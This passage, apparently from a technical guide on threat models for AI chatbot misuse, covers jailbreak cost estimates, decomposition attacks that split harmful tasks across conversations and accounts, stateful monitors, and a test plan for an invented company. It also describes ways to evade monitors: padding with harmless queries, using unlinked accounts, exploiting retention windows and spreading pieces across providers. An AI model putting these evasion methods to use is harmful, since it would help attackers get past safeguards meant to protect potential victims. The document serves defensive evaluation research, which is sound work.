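The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true. Some harmful goals are harder to achieve than others, so retries help less than the formula suggests. If half of all goals had a 2 percent chance per attempt and the other half had none, the average would still be 1 percent, but 100 unpunished attempts would succeed for only about 43 percent of goals. The live attacks on TurnGate show a similar pattern. Their success rate rose from 26 percent after one round to just under 68 percent after five, whereas it would have reached about 78 percent if the rounds had been independent and every goal had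 the same chance.

An attacker who learns from his failures breaks the assumption in the other direction, because his later attempts are more likely to succeed than his first. The provider can also lower his chance of success without closing his account, by applying a stricter refusal boundary to flagged users, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra.

The accounts may not be independent either. If the provider can tell that the same person controls all 20 and closes them together at the first flag, the attacker's chance falls back to about 5 percent. A threat model that allows the attacker 20 accounts should therefore state whether the provider can link them.

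### FAR.AI's estimate of the price

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online communities. Of these, 23 are ways of presenting a harmful request, and the others add something to it, such as a persona, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. The blocks can form more than 100 million different attacks. The team tested 1,500 of these on each model. It drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester put together the other 500 by hand.

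The tests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 harmful requests, and a universal jailbreak had to work on at least 54 of them (75 percent). To limit costs, the team first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain and then on 24 others, dropping it if it failed on more than half at either stage. They ran only the remaining attacks on the full set.

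| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average spending per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost of finding one in a given domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 | Above $14,000 |

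The cost ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where the estimate is above $14,000 for all four models. Grok 4.5 had no universal biology jailbreak, even among the expert-guided attacks. The $58 average covers jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, so FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is wrong to suggest that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain.

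Expertise made a large difference for Grok and Gemini. For Grok, 6 percent of the attacks in the random search were universal in some domain, compared with 77 percent of those the expert selected. For Gemini, the share rose from 2 to 46 percent. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any model, so someone who focused on one might do even better. The same expertise produced no universal attacks on the two stronger models.

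The table contains two measures of cost that are easy to confuse. The average is what FAR.AI spent on its random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. At $58 each, the 63 jailbreaks cost about $3,700 in total. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be small variations on the same idea. The average for a single domain can be even lower. For cyberattacks on Grok, it is $24 in the announcement, while the other measure is $206.

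That other measure follows an imaginary attacker who takes random candidates one at a time. He tries each on 8 requests and discards it if it works on fewer than half. He tests the survivors on 103 requests in all, enough to be fairly confident that a jailbreak is universal, and stops at the first one that passes. His cost is approximately

price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × a correction for near-duplicates.

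If 5 percent of candidates pass the quick screen, the attacker uses an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 ≈ 13 queries per candidate, compared with 103 if he tested every candidate fully. Timm and colleagues estimate that without the screen he would spend $719 to $954 on Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini, again excluding biology.

For models where no universal jailbreak was found, the $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. Finding none in 1,000 random attacks doesn't show that none exist, since a success rate of 3 in 1,000 would still produce no successes about 5 percent of the time. Timm and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to estimate the least an attacker would probably have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. The bound applies only to an attacker who searches the same pool of attacks in the same way, and one with a better method could spend less.

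All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They include the price of queries but not the work of building the toolkit or any accounts lost. At the flag rate in the example above, an account would, on average, be lost before it completed one screen of eight requests. FAR.AI accepts that its figures are more useful for comparing models than as real prices, and the order of the models stayed the same when the team varied its assumptions.

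The automated judge may have made the counts too low. Compared with human labels, it counted 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 percent of successful ones. If it missed the same share for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on 90 percent of requests would appear to work on about 69 percent and fall short of the threshold. The judge probably doesn't explain the zeros, though, because people checked 100 random responses from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks.

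A more important limitation is that the team excluded attacks that adapt to the target. The imaginary attacker learns which candidates work, but he never changes a candidate in response to the model's answers. Some attacks had a second turn, but its text was fixed. In the terms of Li and colleagues, the attacker does not branch or refine his strategy, and he can't split a task across conversations. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because searching against a live target for every request would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The exclusion therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with no universal jailbreaks.

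### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

AISI measures how long its experts, who may adapt their attacks as they go, need to find a universal jailbreak. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found one in every system it had tested. The report compares attempts to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

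The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The arithmetic is right, but two systems are not enough to establish a trend. AISI says that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and harms one compares. Davies (2025), who heads AISI's team of attackers, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. A developer that quotes the 5 hours without naming the domain would make the model look much safer in other domains than it is.

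Experts can also find jailbreaks that FAR.AI's search misses. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 among their 1,500 fixed attacks. AISI found one for cyberattacks in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acted over several steps. Even at an assumed $500 an hour, six hours would cost $3,000, well below the $14,000 that FAR.AI gives as a lower bound for the strongest models.

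The two teams may not have faced the same defenses, because OpenAI updated the safeguards after AISI's test and AISI could not verify the final version. Still, the comparison suggests that defenses can make fixed attacks expensive without making it expensive for an expert who adapts to succeed.

AISI's experts sometimes have help that a real attacker would not have. In a joint project on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its defenses, models with some of the safeguards removed, and the reasoning of its internal monitors. It also switched off some account enforcement and other protections during testing. An outsider with the same skill would probably take longer to find the same jailbreak and might lose accounts. Anyone who reports expert hours should therefore also report what access the testers had.

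Developers can spend far more than any of these testers. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. This figure measures the effort put into the search. Judging the model's resistance also requires knowing which attacks the search tried and what it found.

Dollars and hours measure what the first person to find a jailbreak spent. An attacker who can look up a published jailbreak spends far less, as AISI's 10-minute test shows.

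## Stating what the defender can see and do

A threat model has to describe the defender as well as the attacker: what the monitor reads, how long the provider keeps records, whether the provider can link accounts, and what it can do after the monitor raises a flag.

### Three observation scopes

The table lists the attacks that each of Li and colleagues' observation scopes can reveal. It splits their widest scope, several linked conversations, into two rows because linking conversations within one account is much easier than linking them across accounts.

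| What the monitor reads | Attacks it can reveal | Attacks it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | A request or answer that is harmful by itself | Gradual escalation and decomposition, if every turn looks acceptable |
| One conversation | Escalation, repeated rewording after refusals, decomposition within the conversation | Parallel branches and tasks split across conversations |
| All conversations of one account | Branches and pieces sent from that account | Pieces sent from other accounts |
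| Conversations of several linked accounts | Pieces sent from any of those accounts | Pieces sent from unlinked accounts or to other providers |

Tests do not always separate the last two rows. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of decomposition attacks on AI agents, clears the history between subtasks to imitate attackers who use a different account for each one. A new conversation and a new account are indistinguishable to a model without memory, but not to a monitor that keeps records by account. Such a test therefore measures the model's refusals but not what an account-level monitor would catch.

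A monitor can also miss an attack when it can see all the evidence. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a monitor that judged one conversation at a time caught all 26 attacks that were still recognizable from a single conversation. After the researchers rewrote the revealing messages, it caught 54 percent. A model that read the complete log of all the conversations did no better, at 50 percent, but it caught 73 percent when it read only a selection from the log.

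Monitors may also rely on the wrong evidence. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) tried to predict whether an attack would succeed from the shape of the conversation, representing each message as a point in space and measuring the path between points. On 7,525 Crescendo conversations, its classifiers reached an AUC of 0.99, mostly because failed attacks continued to the eight-turn limit while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. When the comparison used only the first six turns of longer conversations, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Some of this signal was available after two turns, which would be early enough to act on. But every conversation in the study was an attack, so the results don't show that the method can distinguish attackers from honest users.

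### Stateful defenses for image classifiers

A stateful defense records a user's queries and uses them in later decisions. Much of the early research on such defenses concerned image classifiers. An attacker who can't inspect a classifier may submit many slightly altered versions of a picture until one of them gets the wrong label. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Chen, Carlini and Wagner compared each new image with a window of earlier queries, since a run of near-duplicates suggests such an attack.

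*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work that followed. Later systems made the comparison faster, or compared perceptual hashes, short codes for how a picture looks, to reduce false alarms. Ryan Feng and colleagues then developed an adaptive attack on these defenses in their 2023 paper, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-Box Attacks*.

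A chatbot's monitor has a harder task, because the pieces of a decomposed plan may not resemble each other. The fraudster's question about how companies approve payments has little in common with his question about what makes an email brisk. To connect them, the monitor has to infer what they could be used for together.

### The Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

Brown and colleagues built a set of test questions, the Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, to measure how much decomposition helps an attacker and how easily a defender can detect it. The attacker runs a weak model W without safeguards on his own computer, but it lacks the knowledge for the task. He can also query a strong model S, which has that knowledge but refuses harmful requests. As in Glukhov and colleagues' tests, the weak model splits the task into harmless-looking questions for the strong one and combines the answers.

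They define misuse uplift on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks that the attack completes correctly and r_weak is the share that W completes when asked directly. If W alone manages 30 percent and the attack manages 50 percent, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

The formula is informative only for tasks that W can't do and S won't do, and existing collections contained few of these. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 percent of the questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, without refusing. The team therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more harmful, and kept only those that passed three filters:

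- Answerable: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose the same answer. This left 4,042 questions.
- Refused: Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have strong safety training, served as the test of refusal. This left 1,227.
- Difficult: an ensemble of two weaker open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, answered wrongly in at least four of five runs.

About 1 percent of the candidates were kept, leaving 50 biology questions. The paper gives the number of candidates as 4,800 in one place and 7,500 in another. The answer key is based on agreement between models, so it could contain errors that the models share.

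GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of the 50 questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. Under decomposition, the rate rose to 50.6 percent. The best of the four jailbreaks reached 18.7 percent with the same budget of 12 calls to GPT-5 per question. The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, with extra training on harmless examples of splitting up questions. Without this training, decomposition reached 45.3 percent.

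The rise from 1.3 to 50.6 percent shows how far decomposition got around GPT-5's refusals. The uplift from GPT-5 is smaller, 20 to 25 points by the formula, because guessing on four-option questions scores 25 percent and Qwen scored about 30 percent when it split, answered and recombined the questions without help.

Decomposition had a smaller advantage against models that refused less. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7 percent of the questions correctly when asked directly, 82 percent under decomposition and almost 89 percent under the best jailbreaks. The uplift was also lower on a smaller set of 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them.

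The uplift also depends on the attacker's own model. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, scored 73 percent both alone and with GPT-5's help, so the uplift was zero. With Llama 3.1 405B the uplift was 37 points, partly because Llama refused some of the questions, and an attacker could remove those refusals. An uplift figure is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the weak model, and it will shrink as open models improve. Brown and colleagues point out that some uplift could remain even if the attacker had the same model as the provider, because the provider may run it a hundred times faster.

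### Detecting users instead of prompts

The defender in this threat model can trace all of a user's queries to a stable identity, such as an account, and tries to flag the attacker before he completes the task. The team made the harmful examples by decomposing the refused questions and the harmless ones by decomposing ordinary WMDP questions, which leading models answer freely.

| Monitor | What it reads | AUC on decomposed queries | AUC on jailbreak prompts |
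|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, off the shelf | One prompt | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on the attack | One prompt | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on the attack | The user's most suspicious prompts | 0.79 | not reported |
| Llama 3 70B | One prompt | 0.71 | not reported |
| Llama 3 70B | The user's most suspicious prompts | 0.86 | not reported |

The off-the-shelf monitor did little better than chance on decomposed queries. Training helped, but the team trained the monitor on a fifth of the prompts from the same attack they then tested it against, which a real provider could seldom do. The wider view mainly helped the larger model, which was better at reasoning about several prompts together.

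The simplest way to give a monitor this wider view is a rolling window of the user's latest prompts. An attacker can defeat it by sending harmless prompts between the harmful ones. If each prompt has a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful, a 30-prompt window contains no harmful prompts about 74 percent of the time (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). Brown and colleagues instead used a buffer that keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts, however old they are. One classifier scores each prompt separately to decide which ones stay, and a second reads the buffer and decides whether to flag the user.

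The buffer helps most when the attacker hides among many harmless queries. With thresholds set to catch 90 percent of the harmful cases, reducing the share of harmful queries from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 lowered the one-prompt monitor's precision from 16 to 0.3 percent, but lowered the buffer's only from 19 to 14 percent. Even so, more than four out of five of the buffer's flags were wrong, and the team concludes that mixing in harmless queries can still cause many more false alarms for every classifier it tried. The buffer also relies on the first classifier to select which prompts to keep. If a piece of the plan looks less suspicious than the user's ordinary questions, it is dropped before reaching the second classifier.

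Much of the result depends on the assumption that the attacker keeps a stable identity. If the attacker sends each piece from a new account, every buffer contains only one piece of the plan, and the defense can only judge single prompts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that changing accounts costs money, may look unusual, and would be harder if providers checked identities as banks do. They also note that Anthropic stopped the GTG-1002 espionage campaign partly by finding and banning the accounts involved. That case shows that a provider can sometimes link an attacker's accounts, but not how often other campaigns avoid being linked.

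### Tracking what a user has obtained

Scoring each prompt for suspicion works badly when an attack is split into prompts that don't look suspicious individually. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks what the model has delivered to the user instead of what the user seems to want. Experts first list the components of each attack. For a phishing kit, these might include a page that captures passwords and an email that leads people to it. After each conversation, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and identifies which components they contain. The system adds these components to the user's inventory, never removes them, and flags the user once the inventory contains a set fraction of the components of any listed attack.

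Suppose a user obtains the email in March, asks 50 questions about cooking, and obtains the page in June. Neither the cooking questions nor ten more requests for the email would add anything to the inventory. The flag is also easy to explain to a reviewer, because it lists the components the user has collected.

In Isak and Dressman's tests on nine models, attacks succeeded 18.7 percent of the time when the whole task was in one prompt, 26 percent when it was spread over the turns of one conversation, and 37.4 percent when each piece had its own conversation. An attack counted as successful if it produced at least half of the required components. Splitting the task made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

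In a comparison of three detectors on 336 scenarios, one that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6 percent of the attacks, one that read the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's history caught 72 percent, and Magnet caught 75 percent. All three had a precision of about 95 percent. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number, were 61.0, 81.8 and 84.0 percent, in the same order.

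Most of the gain thus came from looking across conversations, and keeping an inventory added little. The inventory did make the detector steadier when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one suspicious conversation. With 25 copies, recall fell from 59 to 43 percent for the message-based detector and from 73 to 66 percent for Magnet. But the pattern is irregular, since the message-based detector did better with 15 copies than with none.

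Magnet can't detect an attack that the experts have not listed. The tests covered two kinds of harm, which favors a system that depends on such a list. They also used a balanced set of scenarios, so Magnet's precision would be lower on real traffic. Like the buffer, Magnet assumes that the attacker uses one user ID.

### Linking accounts by the content of requests

When an attacker uses several accounts, the provider may be able to connect them because their requests serve the same purpose. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack and a monitor built to detect it. In the attack, the open model gpt-oss-120b receives a hacking exercise and delegates parts of it to GPT-5.2 agents, describing each part as ordinary engineering. On a difficult set of exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and 37 to 40 percent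 with the GPT-5.2 agents. A standard monitor caught nearly all attacks that stayed within one agent's conversation, but only about 20 percent of the distributed ones.

The new monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to the nearest cluster of similar requests from all accounts. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
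3. The cluster keeps its most suspicious entries and discards duplicates.
4. If the request looks suspicious by itself, or the cluster has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads the related entries together and decides whether to allow the request.

Comparing each request with a limited number of clusters takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier transcript. The slow fourth step affects few requests, and the system added almost no delay for about 99 percent of traffic. It detected distributed attacks about 30 percent earlier than standard monitors. In two months of testing by people who knew how it worked, it also detected ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack across accounts.

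The tests used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. That is a much higher attack rate than the 20 in a million in Axelsson's example. Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew.

### Attackers whose accounts can't be linked

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) argues that no monitor can identify these attacks from the content of requests alone. Suppose three accounts each ask for one component of a malicious program. The accounts could belong to one person, who combines the answers on his own computer, or to three strangers with ordinary projects. If the provider's records are the same in both cases, any monitor that relies on them will act the same way, so it must either let the attacker through or block the strangers. A better language model doesn't help, because the records don't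 show who receives the answers.

They also calculate the cost to honest users. If the attacker makes only one attempt, and nothing in the records distinguishes his requests from honest ones, the lowest success rate to which any defense can hold him is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the number of honest requests that the provider expects to block. D is the smallest number it would have to block to be certain of stopping the fraudster. Suppose ten honest users ask for a letter announcing a change of bank, and more than ten ask for each of the other pieces the fraudster needs. The provider can stop him for certain with the fewest blocked requests by refusing everyone the letter, so D = 10. If the provider is willing to block only two honest requests on average (B = 2), he still succeeds 80 percent of the time.

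To test this, the team prepared 91 harmful programming tasks made up of 365 harmless-looking components, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same components. A defense could block at most 1 percent of these harmless requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. The best defense within both limits was a sequential monitor, which evaluates each request together with a running summary of earlier ones, but 97.6 percent of attacks still succeeded against it. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the same monitor with the same threshold let through only 2.5 percent of attacks, but it also blocked 65 percent of the harmless requests for the same components. Even a monitor given the exact component each request would provide had to block 22 percent of these harmless requests to stop every attack.

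Account history can supply the missing evidence. If honest users keep their accounts for a long time and the attacker always uses new ones, the provider can refuse certain components to new accounts. Under the conditions most favorable to this rule, it stopped all attacks while blocking 0.8 percent of the matching harmless requests. But when the attacker could retry, he succeeded 37 percent of the time with two attempts per component and 92 percent with sixteen, within about the same limit on false blocks. The rule also restricts every new customer, and an attacker could get around it by opening accounts months in advance.

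Sun and colleagues adapted the clustering monitor for their tests, and it blocked nothing on their data, perhaps partly because their version read only requests, while the original also read the agents' actions. The harmless traffic also differed. In the original tests it came from general coding and web tasks, so a cluster of similar suspicious requests was good evidence of a campaign. In the later tests, honest users wanted the same components as the attacker, so similarity was poor evidence. Which result is closer to a real service depends on how many honest users ask for the same things as attackers, and neither paper measured this. The number probably varies by harm, since far more people need a polite business letter than an unusual laboratory procedure.

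### Limits on the defender's view

A provider that can link conversations may still be unable to read them all. The buffer and the clusters both exist because a monitor can't process months of text at once, and each discards most of what it receives. A threat model should state how much the monitor keeps and how it chooses what to keep, since an attacker who knows the selection rule can try to write messages that the monitor will discard.

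Reading the model's responses causes delay. A monitor that reads only the request can work while the model is still processing it, so the user notices no delay. As Sun and colleagues point out, a monitor that reads the response must either hold the text back until the check is done or let the user see the beginning before it can block the rest. If the beginning contains the missing piece of the plan, the block comes too late. Shen and colleagues' definition of the closure turn assumes that the monitor holds the text back.

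Data-retention terms limit how far back a monitor can look. If a provider deletes conversations after 30 days, an attacker who sends one piece of a harmful task every 31 days starts with an empty record each time. If a business customer's contract requires immediate deletion, no monitor can connect that customer's conversations. The provider could keep a summary instead of the text, such as an inventory of yes-or-no marks like Magnet's. But a mark showing that someone has obtained part of a phishing kit is also sensitive, especially if it is wrong.

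Linking accounts requires more personal data. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens and IP addresses, which are harder to change than a user ID. The provider would have to collect these from everyone to find a few attackers, and the links could be wrong. Students in the same dormitory may share an IP address, and a company that builds a product on an API may send the requests of thousands of people through one account. A monitor that treats such a group as one person could mistake unrelated requests for parts of a single attack.

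Finally, a provider can't observe what happens at its competitors. If the fraudster gets two pieces from one company's chatbot and two from another's, neither company has the whole plan in its records, however carefully it links accounts. Isak and Dressman expect that attackers would do even better by sending each piece to the model least likely to refuse it, though they did not test this. Providers could catch some of these attackers by sharing data about suspicious users, but this would further reduce privacy. A provider that doesn't share data should limit its claim to harm that its own answers make possible.

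### What the provider can do after a flag

The actions open to a provider differ in what they prevent and in who pays for a mistake.

| Action | What it prevents | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a response | Delivery of that answer, though the attacker can reword the request | An honest user who loses one answer |
| End the conversation | Further use of the context the attacker has built up, though he can start again | Honest users in the middle of long tasks |
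| Restrict the account | Answers on risky subjects in all later conversations on that account | Professionals who need those subjects |
| Ban the account | All further use of that account | An honest user who loses the service, and anyone who shares the account |
| Verify identity | Cheap replacement of banned accounts | Everyone who has to prove who they are, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous |
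| Review later | Further misuse, if the review leads to another action | Users whose private conversations the reviewers read |

Withholding a response is the only action in the table that can keep a user from getting the piece that completes a plan, but the monitor has to decide within moments. A later review can take hours and draw on many accounts. Anthropic pieced together the GTG-1002 campaign from evidence in separate conversations, after the group had used the answers. Brown and colleagues designed their clustering monitor to use some of that wider evidence when it decides whether to withhold a response.

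The strength of the evidence also limits which actions are reasonable. At the precision the buffer defense had in the tests, only one in every five to eight flags would be correct. If every flag led to a ban, at least four honest users would lose their accounts for each attacker banned. If every flag led to a ten-minute review, staff would spend roughly an hour finding each attacker. Both figures would be worse on a real service, where attackers are probably rarer.

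Restrictions are less drastic than bans, and a provider can lift them for people it trusts. Anthropic uses access controls and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers. A penetration tester's messages rarely show whether he has permission, but he can document that he does. Identity checks could therefore give some honest users access to work that the provider blocks for everyone else. They would not stop a verified professional who misuses that access, though they would make him easier to find afterward.

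For most other users, identity checks are a burden, and they mainly help make the remaining actions effective. As the example of the attacker with 20 accounts showed, bans achieve little if new accounts are easy to get. Sun and colleagues list several other ways to make new accounts harder to get or to link them, including payment, reputation, request limits, and privacy-preserving credentials, which could let a user prove that he has no other account without revealing his name. These measures give the monitor more of each user's requests to judge or leave the attacker with fewer attempts, but they don't make the monitor better at recognizing harm.

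A provider worried about invoice fraud might state that its monitor reads each response before delivery, together with the whole conversation. The provider keeps the 30 most suspicious requests from each account for 30 days and links accounts that share a payment card. It can withhold a response immediately, but it bans an account only after a person has reviewed the flag. If an attacker pays for 20 accounts with 20 different cards, the provider can't link them, so it can claim to stop him only when he assembles enough of the plan in one conversation or on one account.

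## Turning the threat model into a test

Once a provider has described the attacker and its own monitor, it can test its claim by giving testers the attacker's means and having them attack the service. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it considers and what it assumes about them. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans to repeat the assessment as new jailbreaks appear, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough to show that the safeguards meet the requirement. The institute recommends that third parties gather the evidence or assess it.

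### From claim to result

The provider should write the claim before the test begins. If it waits for the results, it can narrow the claim to match them, for example by dropping the one kind of fraud that the defense failed to stop.

The testers then choose harmful goals, and their choice can greatly change the result. When Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested the safeguards in *Constitutional Classifiers*, more than 30 of the testers' reports contained answers to the easiest of ten questions, but only four contained answers to the hardest. The paper recommends using questions that a real attacker would need answered. Each harmful goal also needs a harmless counterpart on the same subject, such as creating a course on preventing fraud. Without one, the testers can't tell whether the monitor detects the harm or only the topic.

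Next, the testers build attackers with the knowledge and budget specified in the threat model. Published attacks are a good starting point but may not be the strongest. Zhang and colleagues divided five published multi-turn attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the part that writes the next message and the part that decides whether to continue, retry or start over. They combined parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming into an attack that outperformed both on 19 of 21 models.

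The attackers should work live against the complete service, because a fault in how its parts fit together can defeat a good classifier. One of Sharma and colleagues' testers seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier flagged the output. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), testing components separately makes weaknesses easier to locate, while testing them together can reveal failures like this one.

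Finally, a judge decides which attacks succeeded. The provider reports the counts, the uncertainty around them and what the test left out.

### A completed threat model

Suppose Tallis, an invented company, runs a chatbot for small businesses and wants to keep it from helping with invoice fraud. Its threat model might look like this.

| Element | Tallis's statement |
|---|---|
| Harm | Theft from a company by diverting the payment of a genuine invoice |
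| Event to prevent | Delivery of the response that completes a usable fraud kit: a letter announcing a supplier's change of bank, and a payment request in a colleague's style |
| Reference attacker | An adult with no accounting experience who writes competently |
| Attacker's goal | One complete kit aimed at one company |
| Attacker's knowledge | The published rules, techniques from public forums, and the fact that a monitor reads whole conversations, but not its threshold |
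| Interface | The chat application, where he can edit his own messages but not the model's replies |
| Attack budget | 20 accounts, 100 conversations of up to 20 turns, $500, one month, and an open model without safeguards |
| Observation scope | Each response before delivery, the whole conversation, and the account's 30 most suspicious requests from the past 30 days |
| Linked accounts | Those that share a payment card |
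| Provider's actions | Withhold a response immediately; ban an account after a person has reviewed the flag |
| Required protection | Fewer than 1 percent of automated attackers succeed |
| Limit on false alarms | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations interrupted, and fewer than 1 in 10 harmless ones about payments |
| Misuse uplift | None claimed |
| Not covered | The API, and kits assembled across unlinked accounts or several companies' chatbots |

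The attacker's open model could probably write both parts of the kit, so Tallis claims no uplift and can promise only that its own service won't supply them.

### The test plan

The budget covers a month of effort, so the natural unit for the test is a campaign, in which one attacker spends up to the whole budget on one goal. To show that fewer than 1 percent of campaigns succeed, Tallis needs about 300 campaigns without a success. It writes a separate goal for each campaign, with a different invented company, supplier and colleague, because repeating one goal 300 times might show only that this goal is hard.

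An automated attacker with the knowledge listed in the table runs these campaigns. It chooses each message after reading the last reply, and it can edit messages, abandon a conversation or switch accounts after a ban. Each campaign can run for up to 2,000 turns, so together they could take 600,000 turns and cost $150,000.

People find attacks that programs miss, so Tallis also includes 30 experienced testers, hired to run one campaign each with a bonus for success. It reports their results separately because combining them with 300 failures by a weak program could make a few successes by people look negligible.

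The judge pools all the responses an attacker received on one account, or on accounts that share a card, and checks whether they contain both parts of the kit in usable form. People grade every near miss and a random sample of the other campaigns without seeing the judge's verdicts. A kit assembled across unlinked accounts does not count against the claim, but Tallis publishes how often this happened.

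To measure false alarms, Tallis runs the monitor on 10,000 ordinary conversations without letting it block anything, and reviewers check what it would have blocked. The monitor fails if they find more than 4 mistakes, because 5 would be too many to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at most 1 in 1,000. It also fails if it interrupts more than 20 of 300 simulated honest users who ask about payments, suppliers and fraud prevention.

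If the defense passes every part of the test, Tallis can publish this sentence:

> In March, 300 automated campaigns and 30 campaigns by hired testers tried to obtain a complete invoice-fraud kit from our chat application. Each could use up to 20 accounts, 100 conversations, $500 and one month. None obtained the complete kit on one account or on accounts sharing a payment card. At 95 percent confidence, such campaigns succeed less than 1 percent of the time when automated and less than 10 percent of the time when run by hired testers, and our monitor wrongly interrupts fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations and fewer than 1 in 10 harmless conversations about payments.

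The sentence is clumsy, but a shorter one would probably claim too much. "Our chatbot resists invoice fraud" would also apply to the API, unlinked accounts and attackers with more money, and the test covered none of these.

### What zero successes show

If each of n independent campaigns succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

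(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1 percent.

A defense that lets 1 percent of campaigns through would still pass this test about one time in 20. The limit is roughly 3/n after n campaigns without a success, so it is about 10 percent for 30 campaigns and 0.1 percent for 3,000. A single success in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. Tallis would then have to fix the weakness and run a new set of campaigns, because repeating only the successful one would show little more than that the fix stops that attack.

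If Tallis had tested 300 single conversations instead of 300 campaigns, the 1 percent limit would apply to each conversation, and an attacker with 100 conversations might still succeed 63 percent of the time. To show that that attacker succeeds less than 5 percent of the time, Tallis would need about 5,800 conversations without a success.

The formula also assumes that the campaigns are independent. If the 300 campaigns were ten slight variations on each of 30 ideas, they might provide little more evidence than 30 independent campaigns. Even if all 300 were independent, the limit would apply only to attacks like those in the test, and an attack that nobody tried might work every time.

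### Common errors

Replaying recorded conversations takes little effort, but it can be misleading for multi-turn attacks because the defended model might have answered the second message differently, and a real attacker would then have changed the third. A reader can often spot this error in the transcripts, where the user responds to things the model never said. Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of their testers' prompts on several versions of their system. The attacks succeeded about 14 percent of the time against the trained model alone, 2 percent with an input classifier, and 0.5 percent with both input and output classifiers. An improved version did better still, but Sharma and colleagues warn that this result may not be representative because the testers had never targeted that version.

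Other tests stop at the first block, although real users can reword the request or start again. Their reports typically show one attempt per goal and no restarts. Live attacks on TurnGate succeeded far more often after five rounds than after one, so a test that stops early can miss many successful attacks. A test can also give the defense credit for a block that comes too late. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the response at any point. They acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate.

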